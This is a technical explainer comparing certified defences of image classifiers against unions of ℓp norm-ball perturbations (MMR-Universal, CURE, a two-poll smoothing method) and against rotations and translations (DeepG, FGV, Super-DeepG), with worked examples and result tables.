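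Jiang and colleagues split the error on a union of two balls into two parts. The first is the error under one of the norms. The second, which they call the alignment error, is the share of inputs that are robust under that norm but not under the other. (Their printed formula requires only that some point in the first ball keeps the right label, when it should require this of every point. Read literally, it would count many inputs that fail under both norms twice.)

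In the best case, every input that fails under one norm also fails under the other, and the union error is the larger of the two errors. In the worst case, no input fails under both norms, and the union error is the sum of the two.

Tramèr and Boneh's results on CIFAR-10 come close to the best case. They trained a network on the stronger of an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack for each image. Its error was 37.5% under ℓ1 attacks and 34.3% under ℓ∞ attacks, and the union error was 38.9%. So only 1.4% of the images were misclassified under the ℓ∞ attacks but not the ℓ1 attacks. If no image had been misclassified under both, the union error would have been 71.8%.

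Most of the lost accuracy came from training one network against both norms, which made it worse at each. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained for a single norm reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks, while the joint network reached 65.7% and 62.5%.

The same calculation works for certificates if "robust" is replaced with "certified". For the ℓ∞ network of Jiang and colleagues, at least 30.3% of the test images had an ℓ∞ certificate but no ℓ2 certificate, so the network loses nearly all of its certified accuracy on the union.

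### Union, convex hull and composition

"Robust to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes" can describe at least three different guarantees. For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) gives a two-pixel picture a score of 1.5, and its answer changes if the score falls by 1.5 or more. The ℓ1 ball has radius 1 and the ℓ∞ ball has radius 0.6.

| Attack space | A most damaging change | Largest fall in the score | Certificate? |
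|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | Yes |
| ℓ∞ ball | (−0.6, −0.6) | 1.2 | Yes |
| Union | (−0.6, −0.6) | 1.2 | Yes |
| Convex hull of the union | (−0.6, −0.6) | 1.2 | Yes |
| Composition | (−1.6, −0.6) | 2.2 | No |

For the union, the attacker uses one ball or the other, so the worst fall is the larger of 1.0 and 1.2.

The convex hull also contains every mixture of changes from the two balls, such as (−0.8, −0.3), which is halfway between (−1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.6). This mixture belongs to neither ball, since its largest change is 0.8 and its changes sum to 1.1. It lowers the score by 1.1, halfway between the falls of 1.0 and 1.2 that those two changes cause. For a linear classifier, a mixture of two changes never does more damage than the worse of the two. Tramèr and Boneh use this fact to prove that a linear classifier has the same error on the hull of two ℓp balls as on their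 union.

In a composition, the attacker applies a full change from one ball and then a full change from the other. The two falls add up to 2.2, so the picture loses its certificate. To defend against this attacker, a defender has to certify the larger set of combined changes, and certificates for the separate balls are not enough to do that.

Mixtures are more dangerous when one of the changes is a rotation or shift. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who divides a budget, for example by using half the permitted rotation and shift together with half the permitted ℓ∞ noise. On CIFAR-10, a network they had trained on both types of change classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one type, and 56.0% when the attacker could divide the budget. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. They also prove that dividing the budget can help the attacker even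 against a linear classifier. A small rotation sometimes does as much damage as the largest one permitted, which leaves part of the budget for noise.

### The ℓ2 ball inside the union and inside the hull

A defender with certificates for an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball also gets some protection against ℓ2 changes without further certification, because the two balls together contain an ℓ2 ball. Croce and Hein calculated its exact size.

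The problem is interesting only if neither ball contains the other. The ℓ1 ball reaches a distance of ε₁ along each axis, so it sticks out of the ℓ∞ ball when ε₁ > ε∞. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball have all d values at ε∞, so their ℓ1 norm is dε∞, and they stick out of the ℓ1 ball when dε∞ > ε₁. The condition is therefore

ε∞ < ε₁ < dε∞.

For CIFAR-10 with ε∞ = 2/255, neither the ℓ1 ball nor the ℓ∞ ball contains the other when the ℓ1 radius is between about 0.008 and 24.1. Croce and Hein chose ε₁ = 2. When they attacked an ordinary network at these radii, no successful change found under one norm lay in the other norm's ball.

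The radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union is

r_union = √( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) ).

The proof finds the shortest change that lies outside both balls. At least one value must change by ε∞ or more, and the absolute changes must sum to at least ε₁. The smallest change that meets the first requirement alters one value by exactly ε∞. The remaining ε₁ − ε∞ must then come from the other d − 1 values, and it is divided equally among them because, for a fixed sum, equal changes give the smallest Euclidean length. The formula is the length of the resulting change.

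The radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the convex hull is

r_hull = ε₁ / √( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α² ),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. If ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, this simplifies to √(ε₁ε∞).

The proof requires finding the flat face of the hull nearest to the centre. Each face lies on a plane v·x = 1, whose distance from the centre is 1/‖v‖₂, so the nearest face has the largest ‖v‖₂. The plane must not cut into either ball, so v·x can be at most 1 on both. By norm duality, the maximum of v·x is ε₁‖v‖∞ on the ℓ1 ball and ε∞‖v‖₁ on the ℓ∞ ball. Therefore, no entry of v can be larger than 1/ε₁ in absolute value, and the absolute values can sum to at most 1/ε∞.

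For a fixed sum, a vector is longest when a few entries hold as much of the sum as possible. The longest permitted v therefore has k entries of size 1/ε₁, where k is the whole-number part of ε₁/ε∞, one entry of size α/ε₁ for the remainder, and zeros elsewhere. Its length is √(k + α²)/ε₁, and the reciprocal of this length gives the formula. Croce and Hein find the same v by working out which corners of the two balls can lie on a common face.

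In the two-pixel example, the shortest change that reaches the boundary of the union is (0.6, 0.4), with length 0.72. The nearest face of the hull, which runs from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.6), is 0.83 from the origin.

The gap is much wider for real photographs. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, the union gives

r_union = √( 0.00784² + 1.992² / 3071 ) ≈ 0.037.

For the hull, ε₁/ε∞ is exactly 255 and α is zero, so

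r_hull = 2 / √255 ≈ 0.125.

Croce and Hein wanted an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, which the hull covers and the union does not. The largest ℓ2 ball in the union is hardly larger than the one in the ℓ1 ball alone, which has radius 2/√3072, or about 0.036. This loss from converting between norms grows with the input dimension d, which does not appear in the hull formula. For CIFAR-10, at the most favourable ratio, ε₁/ε∞ = √d, the radius of the hull's ℓ2 ball is about 5.3 times that of the union's.

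Both results extend to any ℓp norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The radius for the union becomes (ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p), and the radius for the hull becomes ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

### Why the hull guarantee needs an affine classifier

A binary affine classifier decides using a weighted sum plus a constant, so the inputs that receive a given label fill one side of a flat boundary. If both balls lie on that side, so does their convex hull. Certifying both balls therefore certifies the whole hull, and the larger ℓ2 radius applies.

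A single ReLU unit is enough to break this. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, and let a network answer "day" when

0.65 − a + ReLU(0.4 − b)

is positive. The unchanged picture scores 1.05. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6, a is at most 0.6, so the score is at least 0.05. In the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, a + b is at most 1. Since ReLU(0.4 − b) is never less than 0.4 − b, the score is at least 1.05 − a − b, which is again at least 0.05. The network therefore has a certificate for both balls.

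Changing the pixels by (0.7, 0.4) gives a score of −0.05, so the answer becomes "night". This change lies in the hull and has length 0.81, less than the hull's radius of 0.83. The boundary between "day" and "night" has a corner that extends into the gap between the two balls, so only the union's radius of 0.72 is safe.

Tramèr and Boneh show how much such corners can affect the achievable error. In a version of their task with different radii, they construct a non-linear classifier whose error on the union is at most 35%, and they prove that every classifier has an error of at least 50% on the hull. Their classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, so an ℓ1 attacker has to push that feature past zero and gains nothing by going further. An attacker who can mix the two types of change can set the strong feature to zero and use the rest of the budget to cancel the average signal in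 the weak features, so that nothing in the input depends on the label.

A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions, and within each region its scores are affine functions of the input. Croce and Hein use this to recover the hull guarantee. For both ℓ1 and ℓ∞, they measure the distances from x to the nearest side of its region and to the nearest decision boundary within it, and take the smaller as the radius. The two balls with these radii, and therefore their hull, lie within that region and on one side of every decision boundary, so the hull formula gives a valid ℓ2 certificate.

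The size of the region limits the guarantee, so the training method MMR-Universal pushes the sides of the regions away from the training images. When the balls extend across several regions, a verifier that certifies them establishes only their union. In the CIFAR-10 example, that union gives the defender an ℓ2 radius of 0.037, and the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 must be certified separately.

The hull formula may still be a useful rule of thumb for larger networks, where Croce and Hein (2022) conjecture in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* that it holds approximately. They trained versions of one network against only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, using different pairs of radii. The hull formula gives an ℓ2 radius just over 0.6 for every pair, while the union formula gives radii from 0.13 to 0.44. All the versions performed similarly under ℓ2 attacks, which is consistent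 with the hull formula. This is a good reason to leave ℓ2 attacks out of training, which saves time, but failed attacks don't certify ℓ2 robustness.

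## The certified defences that exist for unions of norm balls

Dai and colleagues name one certified defence in their review of defences against attackers who can choose among several types of attack. This is MMR-Universal, which they note handles only unions of ℓp balls. Their list was already incomplete in 2024, because Nandi and colleagues had published a method based on randomized smoothing in 2023. Jiang and colleagues have since added a third, CURE, and there may be others.

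MMR-Universal has a better claim than CURE to be the first deterministic framework for certifying robustness to several norms, because its certificates are also deterministic and it came years earlier. In the CURE paper, Jiang and colleagues call their own framework the first and do not cite MMR-Universal.

Norm balls have exact formulas, so these defences show how far certification gets when the description of the attack space is not an obstacle.

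### MMR-Universal

MMR-Universal relies on the flat-sided regions within which a ReLU network is affine. Each side of a region lies on a plane where the input to one ReLU unit is zero and the unit switches on or off.

If a linear function with weights w is zero on a plane and has the value s at x, the ℓp distance from x to the plane is |s| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Let ρ₁ be the smallest ℓ1 distance from x to any side or decision boundary, and ρ∞ the smallest ℓ∞ distance. Theorem 4.1 of Croce and Hein puts ρ₁ and ρ∞ into the hull formula to give a certified radius for every norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

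The two-pixel network from earlier, with the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, is small enough to work through by hand. For the picture (0.6, 0.4), both ReLU inputs are positive, so the score is 2x₂ − 0.5 = 0.3.

| Plane | Value at the picture | Weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit switches off | 1.0 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second unit switches off | 0.2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
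| Answer changes | 0.3 | (0, 2) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

So ρ₁ is 0.15 and ρ∞ is 0.1. Their ratio is 1.5, whose fractional part α is 0.5, and the ℓ2 radius is 0.15 / √(1.5 − 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.134, compared with a true limit of 0.15. The ℓ1 radius is exact, because in ℓ1 the answer changes before any unit switches. The ℓ∞ radius is smaller than the true limit of 0.15, because the second unit can switch off at 0.1 and the theorem covers only the region.

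In a large network the nearest side is usually very close, so Croce and Hein train the network to push the planes away. For each training image, they add a penalty of max(0, 1 − distance/γ) for each nearby plane, where γ is a target distance. The penalty is 0.5 for a plane at half the target distance and zero for one beyond the target. They apply it in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞, with a separate target and weight for each. It includes all the decision boundaries but only the nearest sides of the region, and the number of sides included falls during training from 20% of the number of hidden units to 5%. A misclassified image has a negative distance to a decision boundary, so the penalty for that boundary is more than 1. There is no ℓ2 penalty because the theorem already covers ℓ2.

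Croce and Hein obtained the published certificates by running separate verifiers on the trained networks, rather than from the theorem itself. These verifiers can handle a ball that extends beyond the region around x. Pushing the region's sides away also helps the verifiers, which lose precision at units that might switch somewhere in the ball. The table gives the results for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The attacks give a lower bound on the union error, and the verifiers give an upper bound.

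| Dataset | Radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Error without attack | Union error | Best upper bound for any other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.0% | 12.4% to 20.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 18.6% | 43.5% to 52.9% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 16.0% | 51.6% to 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 47.0% | 63.8% to 64.6% | 98.0% |

On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal has a certified accuracy of 35.4% against the union. The other methods' upper bounds on robust error range from 98% to 100%, so they certify almost no robustness to the union.

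On traffic signs, the MMR-Universal network is also provably more robust than nine of the ten networks that Croce and Hein compared it with. It errs on at most 52.4% of images under attack, and attacks caused more errors than that in each of those nine. On CIFAR-10, a network that combined an ℓ∞ version of the penalty with adversarial training may well be more robust than MMR-Universal. Attacks caused errors on 50.8% of images for that network and 63.8% for MMR-Universal, but the verifiers could not certify that network on the union for any image. MMR-Universal also misclassifies 47% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, twice as many as an ordinary network of the same small design.

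The range on MNIST is wide mostly because of limits in verification. For ℓ∞, the attacks and the exact verifier both give an error of 12.4%. For ℓ1, attacks caused errors on 6.4% of images, but the looser verifier could rule out errors only on the 79.2% of images counted in the certified accuracy on the union.

### Two smoothed classifiers

Smoothing with uniform noise and smoothing with Gaussian noise produce different classifiers, so Nandi and colleagues build one classifier from both. For each image, they poll the same network once on copies with uniform noise and once on copies with Gaussian noise. Each poll returns a label with an ℓ1 radius and an ℓ2 radius, or abstains if the vote is too close. A fixed rule then combines the two results.

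| Results of the two polls | Output | Certified radius for each norm |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | That label | The larger of the two |
| One poll abstains | The other poll's label | The other poll's radius |
| Different labels, or both abstain | Abstain | 0 |

The larger radius guarantees only that the classifier will not switch to another label, since it may still abstain. Suppose both polls label a photograph "day", with an ℓ1 radius of 0.9 from the uniform poll and 0.4 from the Gaussian poll. The combined classifier then has a stated ℓ1 radius of 0.9. If an attacker makes a change of ℓ1 size 0.7, the uniform poll must still favour "day", but the Gaussian poll may switch to "night". The two polls would then disagree, and the classifier would abstain. The answer "day" is guaranteed only for changes of ℓ1 size up to 0.4, where both polls must favour it.

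Even the weaker guarantee can fail when the polls are estimated by sampling. Near the edge of its radius, the uniform poll may favour "day" by such a small margin that a sample of noisy copies cannot confirm the lead, and the poll abstains. The rule then outputs the Gaussian poll's label, which may be "night", whereas a classifier with only the uniform poll would have abstained. Abstaining whenever either poll does would close this gap. It would also lower ordinary accuracy somewhat, because the combined classifier gains accuracy by using one poll's label when the other abstains. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, this substitution raised accuracy from 59.3% to 60.3%.

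With that repair, the method certifies that no input in the union of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ2 ball gets a wrong label, because the uniform poll blocks wrong labels in the first ball and the Gaussian poll blocks them in the second. This may be enough for a content filter that passes doubtful posts to a person. A certificate in the usual sense also requires the decision to stay the same. To get that from this classifier, a defender has to take the smaller radius for each norm, which leaves almost no ℓ2 protection. Converting the uniform poll's ℓ1 radius to ℓ2 divides it by √3072, or about 55, so an ℓ1 radius of 0.8 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 0.014.

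Nandi and colleagues report the average certified radius over the CIFAR-10 test images, counting misclassified images as zero. They compare methods at equal ordinary accuracy because more noise increases the radii of some images but makes the classifier get others wrong. The strongest earlier method in their comparison uses only Gaussian noise and penalises inconsistent answers during training.

| Ordinary accuracy | Gaussian noise alone, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | Two polls, ℓ1 | Two polls, ℓ2 |
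|---|---|---|---|
| about 45% | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.769 |
| about 60% | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| about 71% | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| about 74% | 0.545 | 0.577 | 0.556 |

The gains are modest, and at 71% accuracy the average ℓ2 radius is slightly worse. To isolate the effect of the second, uniform poll, Nandi and colleagues also certified one trained network with and without it. Adding the poll raised the average ℓ1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783, an improvement of less than 6%, and left the ℓ2 radius at 0.742. However, the resulting guarantee allows abstentions.

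The training matters more than the rule. The network learns from images with both Gaussian and uniform noise added, and a penalty keeps its outputs on these images close to its outputs on images with only one type of noise. In one setting, this penalty raised the average ℓ2 radius from 0.570 to 0.742 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. However, average radii do not give the certified accuracy on a union, which depends on how many images have a large enough radius in both norms at once.

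### CURE

Jiang and colleagues train a network against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes together. For ℓ∞ they use SABR, which puts small boxes around adversarial points. For ℓ2 they find the adversarial points with an ℓ2 attack and use boxes a hundred-thousandth as wide as the box around the full ℓ2 ball.

A box that small is nearly a single point, so the ℓ2 loss is almost the same as in adversarial training. Yet Jiang and colleagues report certifying 56.6% of images with their ℓ2 training and 10.2% with PGD training. Other parts of their training method, such as how it initialises and regularises the weights, may explain much of the difference.

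CURE combines the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses in three ways. CURE-Joint averages them. CURE-Max uses the larger loss for each image. CURE-Random uses the ℓ∞ loss for half of each batch and the ℓ2 loss for the other half, which takes about a third less time than CURE-Joint.

Another technique, bound alignment, targets images that have a certificate under one norm but not the other. For each wrong label, interval bound propagation computes a gap, which is the highest score that label could reach minus the lowest score the right label could fall to. An image has a certificate when all these gaps are negative. For images with a certificate under one norm, bound alignment converts the gaps under each norm into a probability distribution and penalises the difference between the two distributions.

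Jiang and colleagues motivate this with an upper bound on the union error, but the bound is only loosely related to the penalty. The bound is small when the gaps are clearly negative under both norms, whereas the penalty only makes the two patterns of gaps resemble each other. The case for alignment therefore depends on the experiments.

Gradient projection adds information from ordinary training to certified training. It comes from *RAMP* (2024), an adversarial training method by two of CURE's authors. After each pass through the data, gradient projection takes two updates to the network from the same starting point, one from certified training and one from ordinary training, and computes the cosine of the angle between them in each layer. If the cosine is positive, the updates point in broadly similar directions, and the ordinary update is kept, scaled by the cosine. Otherwise, that layer's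 ordinary update is discarded. The network then moves by an equal mix of the certified update and whatever remains of the ordinary one.

CURE-Scratch combines the CURE-Max loss with alignment and projection. CURE-Finetune starts from a network already trained for ℓ∞ and trains it further with the alignment loss, for a fifth as many passes as CURE-Scratch.

Like SABR's, all these training losses are unsound, and the certificates come from a sound verifier, α,β-CROWN, run after training. It bounds the scores with linear functions and splits difficult cases into smaller ones. Jiang and colleagues run it on the full ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls for 1,000 test images. They do not train for ℓ1, explaining that ℓ1 verification is looser, slower and less mature. The CIFAR-10 results below use radii of 1.0 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

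| Training | Certified, union | Certified, ℓ1 | Certified, ℓ2 | Certified, ℓ∞ | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 3.5% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 36.3% | 51.8% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0% | 75.8% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 78.6% |
| CURE-Joint | 21.4% | 38.6% | 34.0% | 23.9% | 51.3% |
| CURE-Random | 24.0% | 34.6% | 28.0% | 28.9% | 53.0% |
| CURE-Max | 16.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 33.9% | 51.5% |
| CURE-Max with alignment | 23.6% | 27.9% | 25.4% | 33.8% | 50.2% |
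| CURE-Scratch | 26.3% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 34.2% | 49.5% |
| CURE-Finetune | 29.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 30.2% | 40.2% |

Training on both norms accounts for most of the improvement, since CURE-Random reaches 24.0% without alignment or projection. Alignment adds 6.8 points to CURE-Max, mostly by raising certified accuracy for ℓ2, the weakest norm, by 5.9 points. The share of images that pass under ℓ2 but fail under another norm shrinks only from 2.7% to 1.8%, so little of the gain comes from making the same images pass under every norm.

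CURE-Finetune has the best result on the union. That result is within a percentage point of its ℓ∞ figure, so nearly every image with an ℓ∞ certificate also has the other two. But CURE-Finetune classifies only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly, 11.6 percentage points below the network trained for ℓ∞ alone.

The abstract of the CURE paper reports improvements in union robustness of "32.0% on MNIST, 25.8% on CIFAR-10, and 10.6% on TinyImagenet", which are gains in percentage points over ℓ∞ training. Certified accuracy rises from 38.5% to 70.5% on MNIST, from 3.5% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 12.9% to 23.5% on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet result is for CURE-Random, and Jiang and colleagues verified only 170 images there, so its lead over CURE-Scratch is two images.

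The gains also depend heavily on the radii. With smaller balls on CIFAR-10 (0.5 for ℓ1, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞), training for ℓ∞ alone gives a certified accuracy of 60.3% on the union, compared with 61.2% for CURE-Scratch. At those radii, ℓ∞ is the hardest of the three norms to defend against, and a network that withstands it usually withstands the others.

### One certificate for several norms

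In the results of Nandi and colleagues, Gaussian noise gives the same average certified radius for ℓ1 as for ℓ2. This is because the ℓ1 norm of a change is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 ball of radius r contains the ℓ1 ball of radius r. It also contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, where d is the number of input values. Every ℓ2 certificate therefore covers the union of all three balls, and special methods for unions are unnecessary if the ℓ2 radius is large enough.

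This works best when the attacker controls few values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses an ℓ2 certificate to cover ℓ∞ changes in network traffic records. With one language model as the classifier, certified accuracy is 76.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 and 69.4% at 0.187, the radius the conversion requires. The ratio of these radii is √14, which fits an attacker who can change fourteen features by up to 0.05 each. The paper describes a certificate designed directly for ℓ∞, using uniform noise in several dimensions, as an open problem.

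For CIFAR-10 the conversion factor is about 55 instead of 3.7, but conversion can still be competitive. The network that Jiang and colleagues trained for ℓ2 alone is certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on 56.5% of images. That ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2.3/255, so it covers the smaller union. By geometry alone, the network's certified accuracy on that union is therefore at least 56.5%, compared with 61.2% for CURE-Scratch.

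The approach fails at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because certifying that radius would require a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The same network has no ℓ∞ certificates at 8/255.

### Different radii

On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal has a certified accuracy of 35.4% and CURE-Scratch has 61.2% at its smaller radii. These figures don't show that CURE-Scratch is better, because they are for different unions of norm balls. Both unions have the same ℓ∞ radius, but MMR-Universal's ℓ1 radius is four times as large as CURE-Scratch's and its ℓ2 radius is less than half as large, so neither union contains the other.

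CURE-Scratch and MMR-Universal can be compared fairly on MNIST. In the smaller of their two settings there, Jiang and colleagues use radii of 1.0 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.1 for ℓ∞, and this union contains the one that Croce and Hein used. CURE-Scratch has a certified accuracy of 97.5% on this union, while MMR-Universal has 79.2% on Croce and Hein's smaller one. Better verification cannot explain the whole difference, because attacks had already reduced MMR-Universal's accuracy to 87.6%.

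Training for several norms explains little of the progress either. The network that Jiang and colleagues trained for ℓ∞ alone reaches 94.9% on the same union. Croce and Hein had found that ℓ∞ training gave digit classifiers no ℓ2 certificates, even at a smaller radius. Most of the improvement since then seems to come from larger networks, better training for single norms and more precise verifiers.

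Defences that are tested with attacks rather than certified are evaluated on much larger ℓ1 balls. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, reported 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with radii of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞. In 2026, *S2O* still used an ℓ1 radius of 12. That radius lets an attacker turn twelve brightness values from black to white, whereas the certified defences on CIFAR-10 allow the equivalent of between half a value and two values.

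Attack-tested defences now also have results on more detailed photographs. *Robust CurveMoE* reports 39.65% accuracy against a union of three norms on a hundred classes of ImageNet, where none of the three certified defences has a published result.

### Rotations and patches

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training on norm balls helps against other kinds of change, namely rotations, shears and changes of scale, contrast and brightness. They averaged certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three combinations of these changes. The average is 28.1% for the network trained for ℓ∞ alone, 32.9% for CURE-Scratch and 34.9% for CURE-Joint. Jiang and colleagues write that CURE-Scratch has the best average, but CURE-Joint's is higher in their own figures. On MNIST the largest gain is 0.6 points. For rotations of up to ten degrees on CIFAR-10, the network trained for ℓ2 alone does best, with 36.6%,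 but it has no certificates for the other two combinations.

The results for patches vary more. Here the attacker can change a two-by-two-pixel square to any values. On MNIST, certified accuracy rises from 68.9% with ℓ∞ training to 77.4% with CURE-Scratch. On CIFAR-10, it is zero for both single-norm networks, 0.1% for CURE-Max, 0.2% for CURE-Joint, 10.1% for CURE-Scratch and 16.0% for CURE-Random. All four CURE networks trained on the same two norms, so training on a union is not enough by itself to produce the gain.

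Jiang and colleagues suggest that norm balls can approximate many other changes, which would explain why norm training helps against them. Training for geometric changes hardly helps against norm balls. Networks that they trained this way had certified accuracies of at most 21.5% on the smaller CIFAR-10 union.

The certificates for rotations and patches do not follow from a certificate for a norm ball. A rotation of ten degrees can move a sharp edge across many pixels and change each of them by far more than 8/255. Jiang and colleagues had to run separate verifiers for geometric changes and patches, and each needed its own description of what the attacker may do. Training on norm balls made some networks easier to certify against rotations, but the proof still required someone to define the set of rotated pictures.

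## Image transformations described by a few parameters

The set of rotated pictures, which Jiang and colleagues had to certify separately from the norm balls, has an exact description. Let φ(x, θ) be the picture that a program produces when it rotates x by the angle θ. If the attacker may choose any angle up to ten degrees in either direction, the attack space is

T(x) = {φ(x, θ) : −10° ≤ θ ≤ 10°}.

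A parametrised attack space is the set of images produced by applying a known transformation φ to an image, with its parameters θ taken from a stated region. The parameters could be a change in brightness, a scaling factor or the two distances of a translation. The attacker chooses only θ, which determines every pixel of the new image.

To rotate an image, a program usually takes each pixel of the new image and finds the point in the old image that moves there. This point rarely falls exactly on the centre of a pixel, so the program blends the four nearest pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. This blending, called bilinear interpolation, causes much of the difficulty in certifying rotations.

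### Why a norm ball is a bad description

If a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is black on the left half and white on the right, rotating it by ten degrees moves the edge across two thin triangles with a total area of about 45 pixels. Some pixels change from black to white, so an ℓ∞ ball needs a radius of 1 to contain the rotated picture, and a ball that large contains every possible picture. The ℓ2 distance between the original and the rotated picture is about 11, compared with a standard radius of 0.5. An ℓ2 ball of radius 11 would also let the attacker repaint any six by six pixel square in any colours.

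The set of rotated pictures is tiny compared with a ball. As the angle changes, the picture traces a curve through a space of 3,072 dimensions. The attacker can only move forwards or backwards along this curve, whereas a ball allows movement in every dimension.

In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network by rotating images by up to 30 degrees, which reduced its accuracy from 88.6% to 21.4%.

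Some parametrised sets are finite, so a defender can run the model on every member. For example, an ImageNet photograph has about 31,000 translations by whole pixels over a distance of at most 100 pixels. But there are infinitely many rotation angles between −10 and 10 degrees. A defender who tests a thousand of them has only run an attack, unless there is also a bound on how much the model's output can change between the tested angles.

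### Enclosing the rotated pictures

Many verifiers accept a set of inputs only as linear constraints on the pixels. The ℓ∞ ball has this form, but *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that geometric transformations do not produce such regions. The defender therefore has to enclose the transformed images in a set that linear constraints can describe.

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each pixel its own range of values. The defender computes these ranges from the range of angles by using interval arithmetic on the sines, cosines and blending weights. Every operation makes the ranges somewhat wider than necessary. The box also ignores the relationship between pixels that depend on the same angle, just as interval bound propagation ignores the relationship between neurons that depend on the same pixel.

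Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a system called DeepG that keeps each pixel between two straight lines, both functions of the angle. They illustrate it with one pixel of a handwritten digit and angles from 0 to 45 degrees, which is 0 to 0.785 radians. DeepG finds the lower line as follows:

1. It computes the pixel's brightness at a few sample angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
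2. It finds the line that stays at or below all the samples and is closest to them on average. Here this is 1.07 − 0.90θ, which may still rise above the true brightness between samples.
3. It bounds the largest such error. If the error at the middle of a short interval is known, and so is a limit on how fast the error changes, then the error across the whole interval is limited too. DeepG keeps splitting the intervals with the worst bounds until the bound is tight enough. In the example, the search returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.
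4. It lowers the line by 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.90θ, is below the true brightness at every angle.

The upper line comes from the same procedure in reverse. The verifier then receives every pixel's lines as functions of the same θ, so it can use how the pixels change together.

DeepG applies this procedure to the whole transformation at once, instead of bounding each sine and product separately. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of the images that the network classified correctly, while linear bounds on each separate operation certified 14% and boxes certified none.

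The network's training also affects how much can be certified. Balunović and colleagues trained digit classifiers in several ways and tried to certify them against translations of up to two pixels. When the training images were randomly translated, random attacks succeeded on only 4% of the correctly classified digits, but DeepG could certify only 46.5%. Adding adversarial training against small pixel changes raised the certified share to 77%, probably because the slack in the enclosure then affected the network's output less.

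### Splitting the range of angles

A defender can also split the range of angles into pieces and certify each one separately. If every piece is certified, so is the whole range. Over a short piece, a pixel's brightness changes nearly linearly with the angle. Halving the piece therefore roughly halves the width of a box, but usually cuts the gap between DeepG's lines to about a quarter.

Boxes are much quicker to compute, however. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a fast verifier, FGV, that uses boxes and very small pieces, and described it in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. It is fast partly because the blending weights depend on the angle and the size of the picture but not on its contents, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every photograph. This made it fast enough to use during training. Each training step picks a random angle, puts a box around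 the pictures for nearby angles and trains the network on its worst-case scores over that box.

Yang and colleagues also certified a network that predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road. For camera rotations of up to two degrees, the proof for a network with ordinary training ruled out almost no steering angles between −90 and 90 degrees. With their training, the proof confined the steering angle to a range that was on average 5.4 degrees wide.

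DeepG's lines can now be computed quickly too. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, introduced Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's slow steps. The best line in step 2 always touches at least one sample, because otherwise a small upward shift would bring it closer to all of them. Super-DeepG therefore tries one candidate line through each sample, which needs no optimisation software. A graphics processor can do this for all the pixels at once. Super-DeepG also replaces the repeated splitting in step 3 with a fixed grid. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to ten degrees, both systems certified 65 of 100 images. DeepG, which runs on an ordinary processor, took about 40 minutes per image, and Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds.

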